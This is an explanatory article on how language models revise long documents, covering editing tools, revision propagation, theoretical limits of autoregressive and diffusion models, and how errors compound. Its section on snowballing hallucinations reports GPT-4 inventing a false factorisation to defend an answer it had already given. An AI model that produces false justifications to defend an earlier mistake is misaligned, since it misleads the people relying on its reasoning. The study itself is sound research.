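# Revision and global editing by language models

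## How language models write, and what revising a whole document requires

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to draft reports, manuals and computer code, and increasingly to revise them. Revision, unlike most drafting, requires keeping track of how distant parts of a document are connected. A writer who changes a number on page 4 has to know that a sentence on page 31 depends on it, and a writer who moves a chapter has to find every reference such as "see chapter 6". Most current models write in order, one small piece at a time, and never go back to change a piece. They can still revise a long document because the text they emit is distinct from the document where that text ends up.

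### Tokens, the context window and writing in order

Language models write in small pieces called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. A figure such as "1,200" often takes two or three tokens. Everything a model can use while it writes has to fit in its context window, including the user's instructions, any documents the user adds, and the response itself. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory. For Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the window holds a million tokens, or around 750,000 English words, but a single response can be at most 128,000 tokens long. A 300,000-token manual therefore fits in the window, but the model cannot write it all out again in one response. Anthropic also warns that accuracy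 and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

Nearly all widely used models are autoregressive. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, conditions each on all the tokens before it, and never alters a token already written. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, give the standard formula. For a text y of T tokens,

p(y) = ∏ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

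The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. If each word is one token, the probability of "Half replied late" is p(Half) × p(replied | Half) × p(late | Half replied).

The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts and could also factor a sentence from its last word to its first, so it does not itself restrict how a model writes. The restriction comes from how the model generates text. It picks a first token, treats it as given, picks a second, and so on. At step 400 it can only choose token 400, and if that token makes it clear that token 12 was a mistake, the model cannot change token 12. Diab (2026) writes in *Reviser* that after a mistake, the model can only add more text. When a report opens with a summary, for example, the model has to summarise sections it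 has not yet written.

Masked diffusion models, a less common kind, start from a row of blanks (masks) and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides of each blank. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At each step it predicts every blank at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and blanks the rest again. Nie, Min and colleagues (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained a successor of the same size on 12 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion and got better results on general, mathematical and coding tests. Once a masked diffusion model has kept a token, it normally can't change it without an added rule. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) compares rules that overwrite kept tokens with rules that blank them again.

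### Fixed tokens and editable documents

An autoregressive language model cannot change a token it has already written, but it can revise its work by writing a new version. The first draft remains unchanged in the context window, where the model can read it like any other text and write a second version after it. The user keeps the later version.

The model can also leave the document in a file outside the model and send instructions for changing it. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a documentation page with examples for the model GPT-6 Astra, describes how this works. The model writes a patch, a short text that lists the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. The developer's own software applies the patch and reports whether it worked, and the model can then send another. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* uses a find-and-replace pair instead, and the old text has to match the file exactly,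 in one place only. If a model tries to change 1,200 to 1,000 in a file where "1,200" appears three times, and sends just the number, the software should return an error requesting more context. The model then has to quote enough of the surrounding sentence to identify the right one.

Once a model has written an edit command, it cannot change the command's tokens any more than it can change other tokens, but it can reverse a bad edit by sending another. (Anthropic's tool once had an undo command, which the April 2025 version removed.) Diab's small experimental model clearly separates the record of edits from the text being edited. The model writes only insert, move, delete and stop actions for a cursor. The record of these actions can only grow, but a separate program replays them to produce a text that can shrink.

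Much of a model's ability to revise therefore depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, files, memory and checks.

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a model answering in a single pass has to get everything right the first time. With thinking turned on, Claude first writes working text in which it tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops what fails, then writes its answer. Users see at most a summary of the working text. Nobody can turn thinking off on several of the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so a test of an older model that answered directly may not predict well how these models perform.

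Reasoning before answering lets a model catch some mistakes before they reach the document and work out what else a correction will affect before wording it. But the model also writes its reasoning one token at a time, in a fixed order. If it abandons an approach, the failed attempt stays in the context and the model continues from there. Thinking tokens also count toward the output limit, so a model with a 128,000-token limit that writes a 100,000-token report has 28,000 tokens left for reasoning. Once the answer begins, the model still can't change the tokens it has already written.

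### Local and global revision

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why writers change their texts, defines an edit as a single coherent insertion, deletion or substitution that leaves the text well formed. Adding "in 1949" to "She died from an illness" is one edit. A revision is what an editor saves, and it may contain many edits. For long documents, though, this distinction is less useful than knowing how much of the rest of the text a change affects.

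A local revision affects only one sentence or paragraph. A global revision requires changes to other parts of the text, which may be distant. Restructuring is a global revision that moves, splits, merges or reorders sections. A global revision has to preserve or restore cross-section consistency, which means agreement between distant passages on facts, names, numbers, terms and references.

The size of an edit has little to do with whether it requires changes elsewhere. An editor can rewrite a whole paragraph to make it shorter without affecting the rest of the document. But in an example from OpenAI's patch documentation, a user asks to rename one small function, and two files have to change because one defines the function and the other calls it.

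*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which describes a document-editing system built at Microsoft, sorts its test cases along similar lines. "Make this paragraph more concise" is a local refinement. A new caption for Figure 3 requires finding every paragraph that cites the figure, and "move Section 4.2 before Section 4.1" is a reorganisation. The paper also describes links that are much harder to see. A distant paragraph may mention the linear scaling in Figure 3 without giving the figure's number. A revised caption can make that paragraph false, and a search for "Figure 3" won't find it.

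Research on revision has mostly studied edits at a smaller scale than the whole document. According to Lan and colleagues, most existing work assigns each edit a single intention, such as fixing grammar or adding information, at one fixed level, typically the sentence. Their full list of public datasets broadly supports this. Of 16 collections of revised text, 11 include sentence-level revisions and 9 go no higher than the paragraph, while 7 reach sections or whole documents. Some of the 16 are successive versions of the same collection, and the list omits datasets that label neither the type of edit nor the reason for it, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field.

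The tools may be part of the reason. Researchers build such a dataset by aligning two versions of a text and computing the differences, and the classical methods for this match strings of characters. Lan and colleagues note that these methods often fail to recognise moved text. A section moved from the end of a report to the middle can then look like one large deletion and one large insertion, which hides the restructuring.

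Document-level data does not settle the matter either. The survey's scheme divides a document revision into paragraph revisions, those into sentence revisions, and those into edits. This records where each edit sits, but not whether one edit made another necessary. *EditPropBench* (2026), a test built on scientific manuscripts, points out the same gap in earlier collections, which generally lack a full map from facts to the sentences that depend on them. It supplies such a map, including sentences that describe a fact in words without repeating the figure.

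### An example: the survey report

A ten-section report on a survey might say in Section 2 that the researchers surveyed 1,200 people, in Section 5 that 600 of them (50%) replied, and in Section 9, which contains the conclusions, that "half" replied.

Then two instructions arrive. The survey went to 1,000 people, not 1,200, and section 6 must move so that it comes before section 3.

Neither instruction mentions section 5 or section 9, and the number 1,200 may not appear in either, so a search for it may find only section 2. But if 600 people replied out of 1,000, both "50%" and "half" are wrong. Moving section 6 doesn't change its wording, but it renumbers several sections and so changes what any "see section 4" in the report refers to. It also changes what readers know when they reach each page. If section 6 uses a term that section 3 introduces, readers now meet the term before its explanation.

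All of this would be an afternoon of routine work for a careful human editor. It is a good test for a model because the dependencies take very different forms: a figure, a percentage, an ordinary English word and the order of the sections.

### The steps of a global revision

In *What Else Needs Fixing?*, Kikuta (2026) calls the underlying task revision propagation, which means making a local edit and then updating whatever depends on it. The task has five steps.

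1. Detect that the change reaches beyond the passage it names.
2. Locate every passage that depends on it.
3. Decide, for each of those passages, whether it must change and what it should now say.
4. Write the changes, either in a new version of the text or as edits to the stored one.
5. Check that the result agrees with itself and that nothing else has changed.

The steps fail in different ways. Kikuta sorts errors into missed edits, unnecessary edits and wrong values. In the survey example, a model that leaves "half" in section 9 has missed an edit, most likely because it failed at one of the first two steps. A model that changes an unrelated "half" has made an unnecessary edit because it misjudged what needed changing. A model that writes "55%" in section 5 has found the right place but calculated the wrong value.

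Kikuta tested six models on 120 cases in which they had to revise a structured record, such as a travel itinerary or an invoice, after a request that mentioned only one change. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, so none was among the strongest of 2026. Given the record, the conversation that had produced it, and a single attempt, they made exactly the right set of changes in 68.3% to 93% of cases. With most of the methods Kikuta tried, most errors were edits the models failed to make.

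These records had at most about a hundred entries, and a program could check the answer against a key. Prose is less structured, so the percentages probably do not carry over to a ten-section report. The tendency toward missed edits seems more likely to carry over, because it is harder to connect the word "half" with the figure 1,200 than to connect two fields of an invoice.

Locating what to revise can also require knowledge that the document does not contain. One of the models, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 81.7% of cases when it saw only the finished record and in 90.3% when it also saw the conversation. Kikuta designed the cases so that some dependencies existed only in the conversation, which explains at least part of the gap. Real documents also have dependencies that are not recorded in the text. For example, a figure in section 9 of a report may come from a table in section 5 without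 any note of the connection.

However, Wang and colleagues argue that giving a model the full document for every edit is expensive and can distract it from the passages that matter. They also point out why the last step is harder for prose than for code. If a programmer renames a function and forgets to update one of the calls to it, a compiler or a test will usually catch the mistake. But a report can give the same figure as "50%" in one place and "600 of 1,000" in another without triggering an error.

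## The limits of writing in a fixed order without erasing

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist for any distribution over texts, but not that a model can calculate them in a reasonable time. For some quite simple kinds of text, a model almost certainly can't.

### Texts that are easy to make but hard to write in order

Suppose a program has to print a sentence that gives a large number and its two prime factors. The easy way is to pick the primes first, say 101 and 103, multiply them to get 10,403, and then print "The prime factors of 10,403 are 101 and 103." The program calculates the product after picking the primes, even though the product appears before them in the sentence.

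An autoregressive model that writes "10403 = 101 × 103" with no notes has to start with the product. It can't change "10403" once it has written it, so it has to find the factors of whatever number it wrote. That is manageable with five digits, but with a thousand digits no known method on an ordinary computer would finish in any useful time. If the equation were reversed ("101 × 103 = 10403"), the model would pick the primes as it went and would only have to multiply them.

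Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, turn this example into a theorem. They compare an autoregressive model with a program that can assemble the whole sentence before printing it. Both must run in polynomial time, meaning that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The program reproduces the right distribution exactly. If no fast algorithm can factor more than 1% of such products, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography, then once the numbers are long enough, the model's output is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the right distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The proof is short. If a model had the right next-token probabilities, anyone could factor such a number by typing "The prime factors of m are", with their number in place of m, and letting the model continue.

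Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, had already proved a similar result using logic. Their proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. For example, the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" is true when A, B and D are true and C is false. Checking a finished text is quick, because a program only has to plug in the values. But a model that has just written the formula has to compute the probability that the first value is "true", which is above zero only if some solution starts that way. Finding out whether a formula has a solution is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for many other search problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

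Lin and colleagues prove that even approximating these probabilities is hard. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, a model that overcame this difficulty would have to have a number of parameters that grows faster than any fixed power of the text's length, however much data and computation went into training. Each alternative they consider has a drawback. An energy-based model, for example, avoids the problem by scoring whole texts, but sampling a text from it can be very slow.

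The theorem about logic requires only that some formulas be hard to solve, and many are easy. In the factoring example, however, nearly every long product is hard to factor.

The closest parallel in ordinary writing is probably the summary at the start of a report. It is a much milder case, because the model can write the summary and then write sections to fit it. But the findings then follow from the summary, when it should be the other way round.

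### The best next token and the best text

A model with perfect next-token probabilities can still end up with a worse text than it could have written. Suppose it has two choices for its first token:

| First token | Its probability | Probability of its best continuation | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, even though the most probable text starts with B. In prose, A might be a common opening with many sensible continuations, and B a rarer opening with only one.

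Trying every text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just 20 tokens. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) formally makes the same distinction between evaluating the next token, which can be fast, and finding the most probable complete text, which is hard. A common compromise is beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one. Keeping two would be enough to find B here.

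Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Window Decoding*, looked for a sign that greedy decoding has gone wrong. They prove that when the greedy text falls behind the best text of the same length, the model must be somewhat unsure at that point, assuming that the best text stays ahead from then on. In the example above, the best continuation after A has probability 0.5. If it had been above 0.6, the greedy text would have had a probability above 0.36 and would have been the better one. However, uncertainty doesn't always mean that greedy decoding has gone wrong, since a model is also unsure when there are several good ways to continue.

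In one method, the decoding program erases text, rather than the model itself. As the model writes, the program tracks the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the entropy in a window of the last four tokens passes a threshold, the program discards those four tokens, writes four new ones with beam search and continues.

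The results are mixed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Phi-3 Medium scored 78.15% with this method, 78.14% with greedy decoding and 76.44% with beam search throughout. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Tang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write the answers and GPT-4o judge them. Leaving out ties, the method beat greedy decoding 66.67% of the time, while beam search beat greedy decoding 46.3% of the time. Compared with ordinary random sampling, the method gained between 0.64 and 2.76 points on MMLU across four models while rewriting few tokens, around 3.5% to 5.5% with Llama 3.1 8B.

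Beam search did worse than greedy decoding on both tests, even though it usually finds more probable texts. So the most probable text is often not the best one, and the gap between 0.30 and 0.36 is a poor measure of how good the writing is. A four-token window also covers only about three words, which is enough to improve a phrase but not to go back and change a summary on page 1.

### What filling in any order adds, and what erasing adds

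Masked diffusion models can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning, so such a model could write the two primes first and the product afterwards. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a left-to-right model can reproduce this ability with only a few extra layers and a context of similar length, if both models write one token per step and have the same kind of network. The left-to-right model writes each token together with its position, and a simple program then sorts the tokens into place. Masked diffusion models still have an advantage in speed, since they can fill many blanks at once.

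Being unable to erase limits both kinds of model much more. Yang and colleagues prove that a masked diffusion model with a context of length S can't solve problems that need more than roughly S³ steps of ordinary computation, and autoregressive models have the same limit. Each intermediate result permanently takes up space in the context. Suppose a model has to search through a million arrangements and uses 100 tokens to check each one. Without erasing, the search takes 100 million tokens, a hundred times what fits in a window of a million. A model that can erase needs room for only about 100 tokens, plus a record of its place in the search.

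Yang and colleagues therefore add three operations to a masked diffusion model, and call the result any-process generation. At each position, the model can turn a token back into a blank (remasking), insert a new blank after it, or delete a blank. They prove that the context then only needs to be as large as the memory the computation uses, however long the computation runs. With a context of polynomial size, the model can solve any problem that needs a polynomial amount of memory, including satisfiability, though it may take an enormous number of steps.

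Insertion also helps with structure, such as the balanced brackets that computer code requires. Every bracket that opens has to close, in the right order and with a bracket of the same kind. This is easy for a model that can insert, because adding a matching pair anywhere in a balanced text leaves it balanced, whereas a model writing from left to right has to keep track of the brackets it has opened. For a variant with at least two kinds of bracket, Yang and colleagues prove that a model with insertion can produce every valid string and no invalid ones, at any length. But for any fixed autoregressive model, there is a length beyond which it can't guarantee that every valid string has a chance of appearing. The theorem applies to models that write the brackets directly, without intermediate steps, and it relies on the fixed depth of their networks. With enough intermediate steps, an autoregressive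 model can in theory compute anything a computer can.

Yang and colleagues also trained small models on Sudoku, where a solver often has to try a number and then erase it. The figures for the models that cannot erase come from earlier work by others.

| Model | Parameters | Training puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no set order for the cells | 42 million | 1.8 million | 9.73% |
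| Autoregressive, trained with an order | 42 million | 1.8 million | 87.18% |
| Masked diffusion, basic version | 6 million | 1.8 million | 6.88% |
| Masked diffusion, best rule for choosing cells | 6 million | 1.8 million | 89.49% |
| Masked diffusion with remasking | 1.2 million | 100 | 99.28% |

The last row is impressive, but a good order accounts for most of the range in this table, raising the autoregressive model by 77 points and the masked diffusion model by 83. This is consistent with the theorem about order, which concerns what some model could compute, not what a model will learn from data. The number of puzzles is also a poor measure of how much each model had to learn from, because solving one puzzle by trial and erasure takes many small steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that each of these steps is easier to learn.

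A later experiment, in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026), separates the effects of order and revision more cleanly. It uses a 125-million-parameter model trained on simple maths problems, with two rules for choosing which blanks to fill and two limits on how many to fill at once. Revision raised accuracy in all four combinations without extra runs of the model. The model also needed fewer revisions with the better rule for choosing blanks, so a good order and the ability to revise are partial substitutes.

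Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is closer to document editing. The task was to disconnect two points in a network by cutting as few links as possible, editing a description of the network step by step. The model that could erase was right 99.92% of the time on networks with ten points. An autoregressive model trained to write the same edits as a list of commands was right 90.32% of the time with four points, 43.04% with five and 0.30% with six.

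They also have a theorem that helps explain this. A list of edits determines the current text, but a model that sees only the list has to replay every edit to work out that text. Under a standard assumption, there are editing processes that no autoregressive model of fixed depth can follow this way unless it takes extra steps, such as writing out the current state from time to time. Models that revise documents by sending patches face the same difficulty, and a harness can remove most of it by showing the model the updated file after each edit. The model can also overwrite text in the file, so if the harness clears old text from the context, the model can erase what it wrote.

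*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, 2025) proves that letting diffusion models remask or replace tokens they have already written allows them to produce distributions they otherwise couldn't, and that they then need much less space for intermediate work.

*LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a masked diffusion model that works in short blocks and takes about log n steps on an input of length n can only solve problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. A model that can overwrite its tokens and takes polynomially many steps can solve everything in NC¹, which includes evaluating deeply nested true-or-false expressions. Researchers generally believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰.

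The proof relies on Barrington's theorem, which turns any computation in NC¹ into a long list of instructions. Each instruction reads one bit of the input and, depending on its value, rearranges five objects in one of two ways. The final arrangement gives the answer. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so a single token can record the current one. The model overwrites that token at every step.

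This comparison is a little uneven, because the model that can overwrite gets far more steps. An autoregressive model with as many steps could carry out the same list of instructions, but it would have to keep every arrangement in its context, so the benefit of overwriting is that it saves space. Zhou and colleagues also built a practical version, which rewrites a draft several times before fixing any tokens. It raised average scores by 11.4 points for one model and 7.7 for another on eight tests of maths, science and code, none of which measures prose.

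### Reasoning, planning ahead and ordinary prose

Current models can avoid the problem in the factoring example because they don't have to begin with their answer. A model with thinking turned on can pick 101 and 103 in its working text, multiply them, and then start its answer with 10,403. In 2021, Lin and colleagues proved that hidden text before the answer lets an autoregressive model escape the limits they identified, while hidden text after the answer adds nothing. A model that answers and then explains itself therefore gets no help from the explanation.

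But this only works if the model is free to choose the primes. If a user supplies the number, the model still has to factor it, however much it thinks beforehand. Revision is more like the second case, because the text already exists and the new parts have to fit it. The limit on models that never erase also applies to their reasoning, unless the harness removes earlier reasoning from the context.

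There are also theoretical reasons to expect models to write coherently. The main theorem in Cao and Vempala's paper gives one for recurrent networks, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. Such a network can be given the opening of a real document and left to write the next k tokens. If training has made its next-token error as small as it can be for a suitable size of network, no checker below a certain size can reliably tell those k tokens from the real ones. The required network size doesn't depend on the length of the document.

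This is probably consistent with the factoring example, in which a small checker can multiply two primes and compare, because the theorem allows the running time to grow exponentially with k. A model with that much time can factor. A second limit matters more for long documents. The guarantee covers only text that follows a real opening, and a model writing a report soon has to continue from its own text.

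Some models also seem to plan ahead without writing anything down. Researchers study this by looking at a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, but it is difficult to tell a plan from a coincidence. *ParaScopes* (2025), which studies what activations reveal about later text, mentions a rival explanation called "breadcrumbs": information the model needs for the current word may happen to be useful for predicting later ones.

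*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore sets a stricter test. A model counts as planning a later word only if some feature in its activations points to that word and suppressing the feature also changes the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is present from information that the model uses. It cites earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, that found signs of a plan at the line break, before the model had started the next line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links this kind of planning to model size, so larger models may do more of it. Planning the end of a line still requires looking much less far ahead than planning section 9 of a report while writing section 2.

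The last objection is that tests on Sudoku and theorems about the hardest cases don't measure how well a model edits prose. The survey report supports this objection.

Changing 1,200 to 1,000 requires the model to divide 600 by 1,000 and write "60%", which takes no search or backtracking and hardly any space. These theorems don't address whether a model notices that "half" in section 9 depends on the figure, so they don't explain the missed edits in Kikuta's tests.

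The problem of fixed openings also applies to prose, in a weaker form. If a model writes "most people replied" in its first paragraph and later works out that only half did, it can't change the first paragraph as it writes. It can contradict itself, admit the mistake, or make the rest of the report fit the wrong claim.

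## How an early mistake affects the text that follows

How much a mistake such as "most people replied" harms a long text depends on whether one mistake makes the next more likely and whether the model can recover.

### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gave the best-known version of the pessimistic case. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, lets e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

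P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of introducing an error that later tokens can't correct, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time. On his slide, LeCun calls autoregressive models "doomed" and says the problem can't be fixed "without a major redesign".

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) converts the formula into a half-life, the length at which the chance of a correct text falls to half. The half-life is about 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token, so it is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. To have an even chance of writing a correct 128,000-token response, a model could average only about one error in 185,000 tokens.

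Miranda also lists the assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from an error. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a September 2025 slide on which LeCun states the independence assumption.

Errors need not be independent for the probability of a correct text to decay exponentially with length. Let eₜ be the chance that token t ruins a text that was correct until then. By the chain rule, the probability that the whole text is correct is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), without assuming independence. Exponential decay requires that these chances not shrink towards zero. If e started at 1% and halved every 100 tokens, the probability of a correct text would never fall below about 23%, however long the text.

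Whether a model can recover depends partly on what counts as correct. If "13 × 7 is 81, no, 91" counts as a correct answer, then writing "81" did not rule out a correct answer. Miranda proposed comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step, but had not yet run the comparison. If the chance at each step is 1% for leaving the track and 10% for returning, a long text would be on track about 91% of the time.

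### Exposure bias

An older reason to expect e to rise as a text grows is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and generation. In training, a model predicts each token from text that a person wrote. When it generates, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. A learner driver has a similar problem if they have only watched experts stay in the middle of the lane and have never been shown how to steer back.

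Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured the effect with a quantity called regret. Let ε be the model's average error per token when it continues human text. Its regret is the total error it makes, relative to a perfect model, when it writes T tokens and has to continue from its own. Under their assumptions,

Tε ≤ regret ≤ T²ε.

Errors don't accumulate at the lower bound, but at the upper bound the error per token grows with the length of the text. If ε is 0.001 and T is 500, the bounds are 0.5 and 250.

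Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. There is no perfect model to compare it with, so they compared it with a version of GPT-2 that had extra training on Wikipedia. They describe the growth in regret, or total error, as near-quadratic, but errors accumulated far more slowly than in the worst case. The total error was 61% above the lower bound with greedy decoding and 39% above it with ordinary random sampling, while the upper bound would allow it to be hundreds of times higher.

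Perplexity, the standard score for language models, does not measure this accumulation of errors because it is based on the average error on human text. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ in how well they continue their own writing.

### Defending a wrong answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives a particularly clear example of one mistake causing another. Asked whether 9677 is a prime number, which it is, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. (The product is 9685.) In a separate conversation, the same model stated correctly that 13 does not divide 9677, so it had produced the false factorisation to support the answer it had already given, not because it lacked the knowledge.

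Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and an early ChatGPT model on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, although a network of fixed depth generally can't work out such answers within a single token. ChatGPT was right 39.87% of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6%. When the models were separately shown the false explanations they had given for their wrong answers, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%.

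The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the recognition figures because they probably exaggerate the models' weakness. Every number in the test was prime, and the right answer to every senator and flight question was no, so a model that tended to give the opposite answers would score very badly.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question greatly reduced errors. The error rate was zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, it had made a false claim that it could identify as false elsewhere. Reasoning first kept the models from committing early to most wrong answers, but when the reasoning contained a mistake, the model still built on it.

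Current models with thinking turned on reason first without a special prompt, so they probably defend wrong answers less often than these figures suggest.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied long tasks in which every step is easy. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (20) and "chair" (−5), the correct totals are 20 and then 15. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so the model can fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

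They begin with the same algebra as LeCun. If every step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, it completes H steps with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives

H = ln s / ln p.

H is the horizon, the length of task the model can complete with probability s. Rounded up, it takes these values:

| Accuracy per step (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
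|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 11 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 106 steps |

The formula that LeCun uses to predict failure also implies that small improvements in accuracy matter a lot on long tasks. If accuracy at each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a model can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

In real models, however, p fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, that answered without thinking. The best, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. The models got worse even when each turn was scored without regard to whether the previous total was right.

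Accuracy could have fallen because of the conversation's length alone. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss with a fully correct history had to come from length, so any further loss as they added errors had to come from the errors.

Larger models handled length better, and several with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But those models also became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, where a model makes more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context. A likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation.

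Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success makes a model less likely to continue a pattern. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. These models are all from 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

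Simpler remedies worked less well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable. It discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which may be even harder for them to correct without such feedback.

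Showing the model only its most recent turns helped. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting a long task into isolated steps mattered more than shortening the context. A completely isolated step leaves little chance to repair an earlier error, so its method also looks a few steps ahead to check each step.

### Longer outputs and separate kinds of failure

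*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks that, like a report, require one long output. Each task had only one right answer, such as a large table of numbers. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, models got only about half of the later ones right. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, which matches items by position, so a model that skips one item can get every later one marked wrong.

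Their controlled experiment avoids most of this problem. The model had to translate a string of DNA letters by a fixed rule, A to T, C to G and the reverse. Each correct answer depends only on the letter being translated, so the researchers could change earlier answers without changing what the next one should be. Corrupting earlier answers made the next one more likely to be wrong, and this effect was larger than the benefit of correcting them. The share of correct answers overall had about twice as much effect as the share among the last ten. Accuracy also fell with length, independently of earlier errors, but 95% of that drop had occurred by about the 67th letter.

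This is evidence against a constant error rate, though the departures from it do not always favour the model. A bad start keeps pushing the rate up, while length alone does not. Amit and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more accurate but made their confidence a less reliable guide to which items were wrong. A reviser therefore has fewer errors to fix but less help in finding them.

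*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) separated three abilities that a single score combines. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead.

Across 20 runs, the model's chance of making a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. It failed to recognize codes it had seen long before, and increasingly reported new codes as duplicates. Its copying and adding stayed fairly steady, and its count was right in all 8,000 steps.

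When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in all 20 runs. Adding a list of the codes already seen reduced mistakes about duplicates but also made the count fail every time. Context that helps a model with one part of a task can therefore harm its performance on another, which matters for any harness that adds retrieved passages or notes to a prompt.

Serval then changed the count in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, which is not irrational, since the instructions had told it to keep a running count. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. A single reminder, given after the irrelevant text had caused an error, was much less reliable. Serval could assess its effect in 15 runs. The count recovered for at least five steps in eight of them, but went wrong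 again in four of those eight.

This experiment used one small model without thinking, and the reminders came from a program that always had the right count. Larger systems can keep exact track of much more. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model kept an exact state through 196 dependent tool calls to compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint. At 99% accuracy per call, all 196 calls would be correct only 14% of the time. The system repeated individual operations and took the most common answer, so the result shows what a model can do with a good harness rather than alone.

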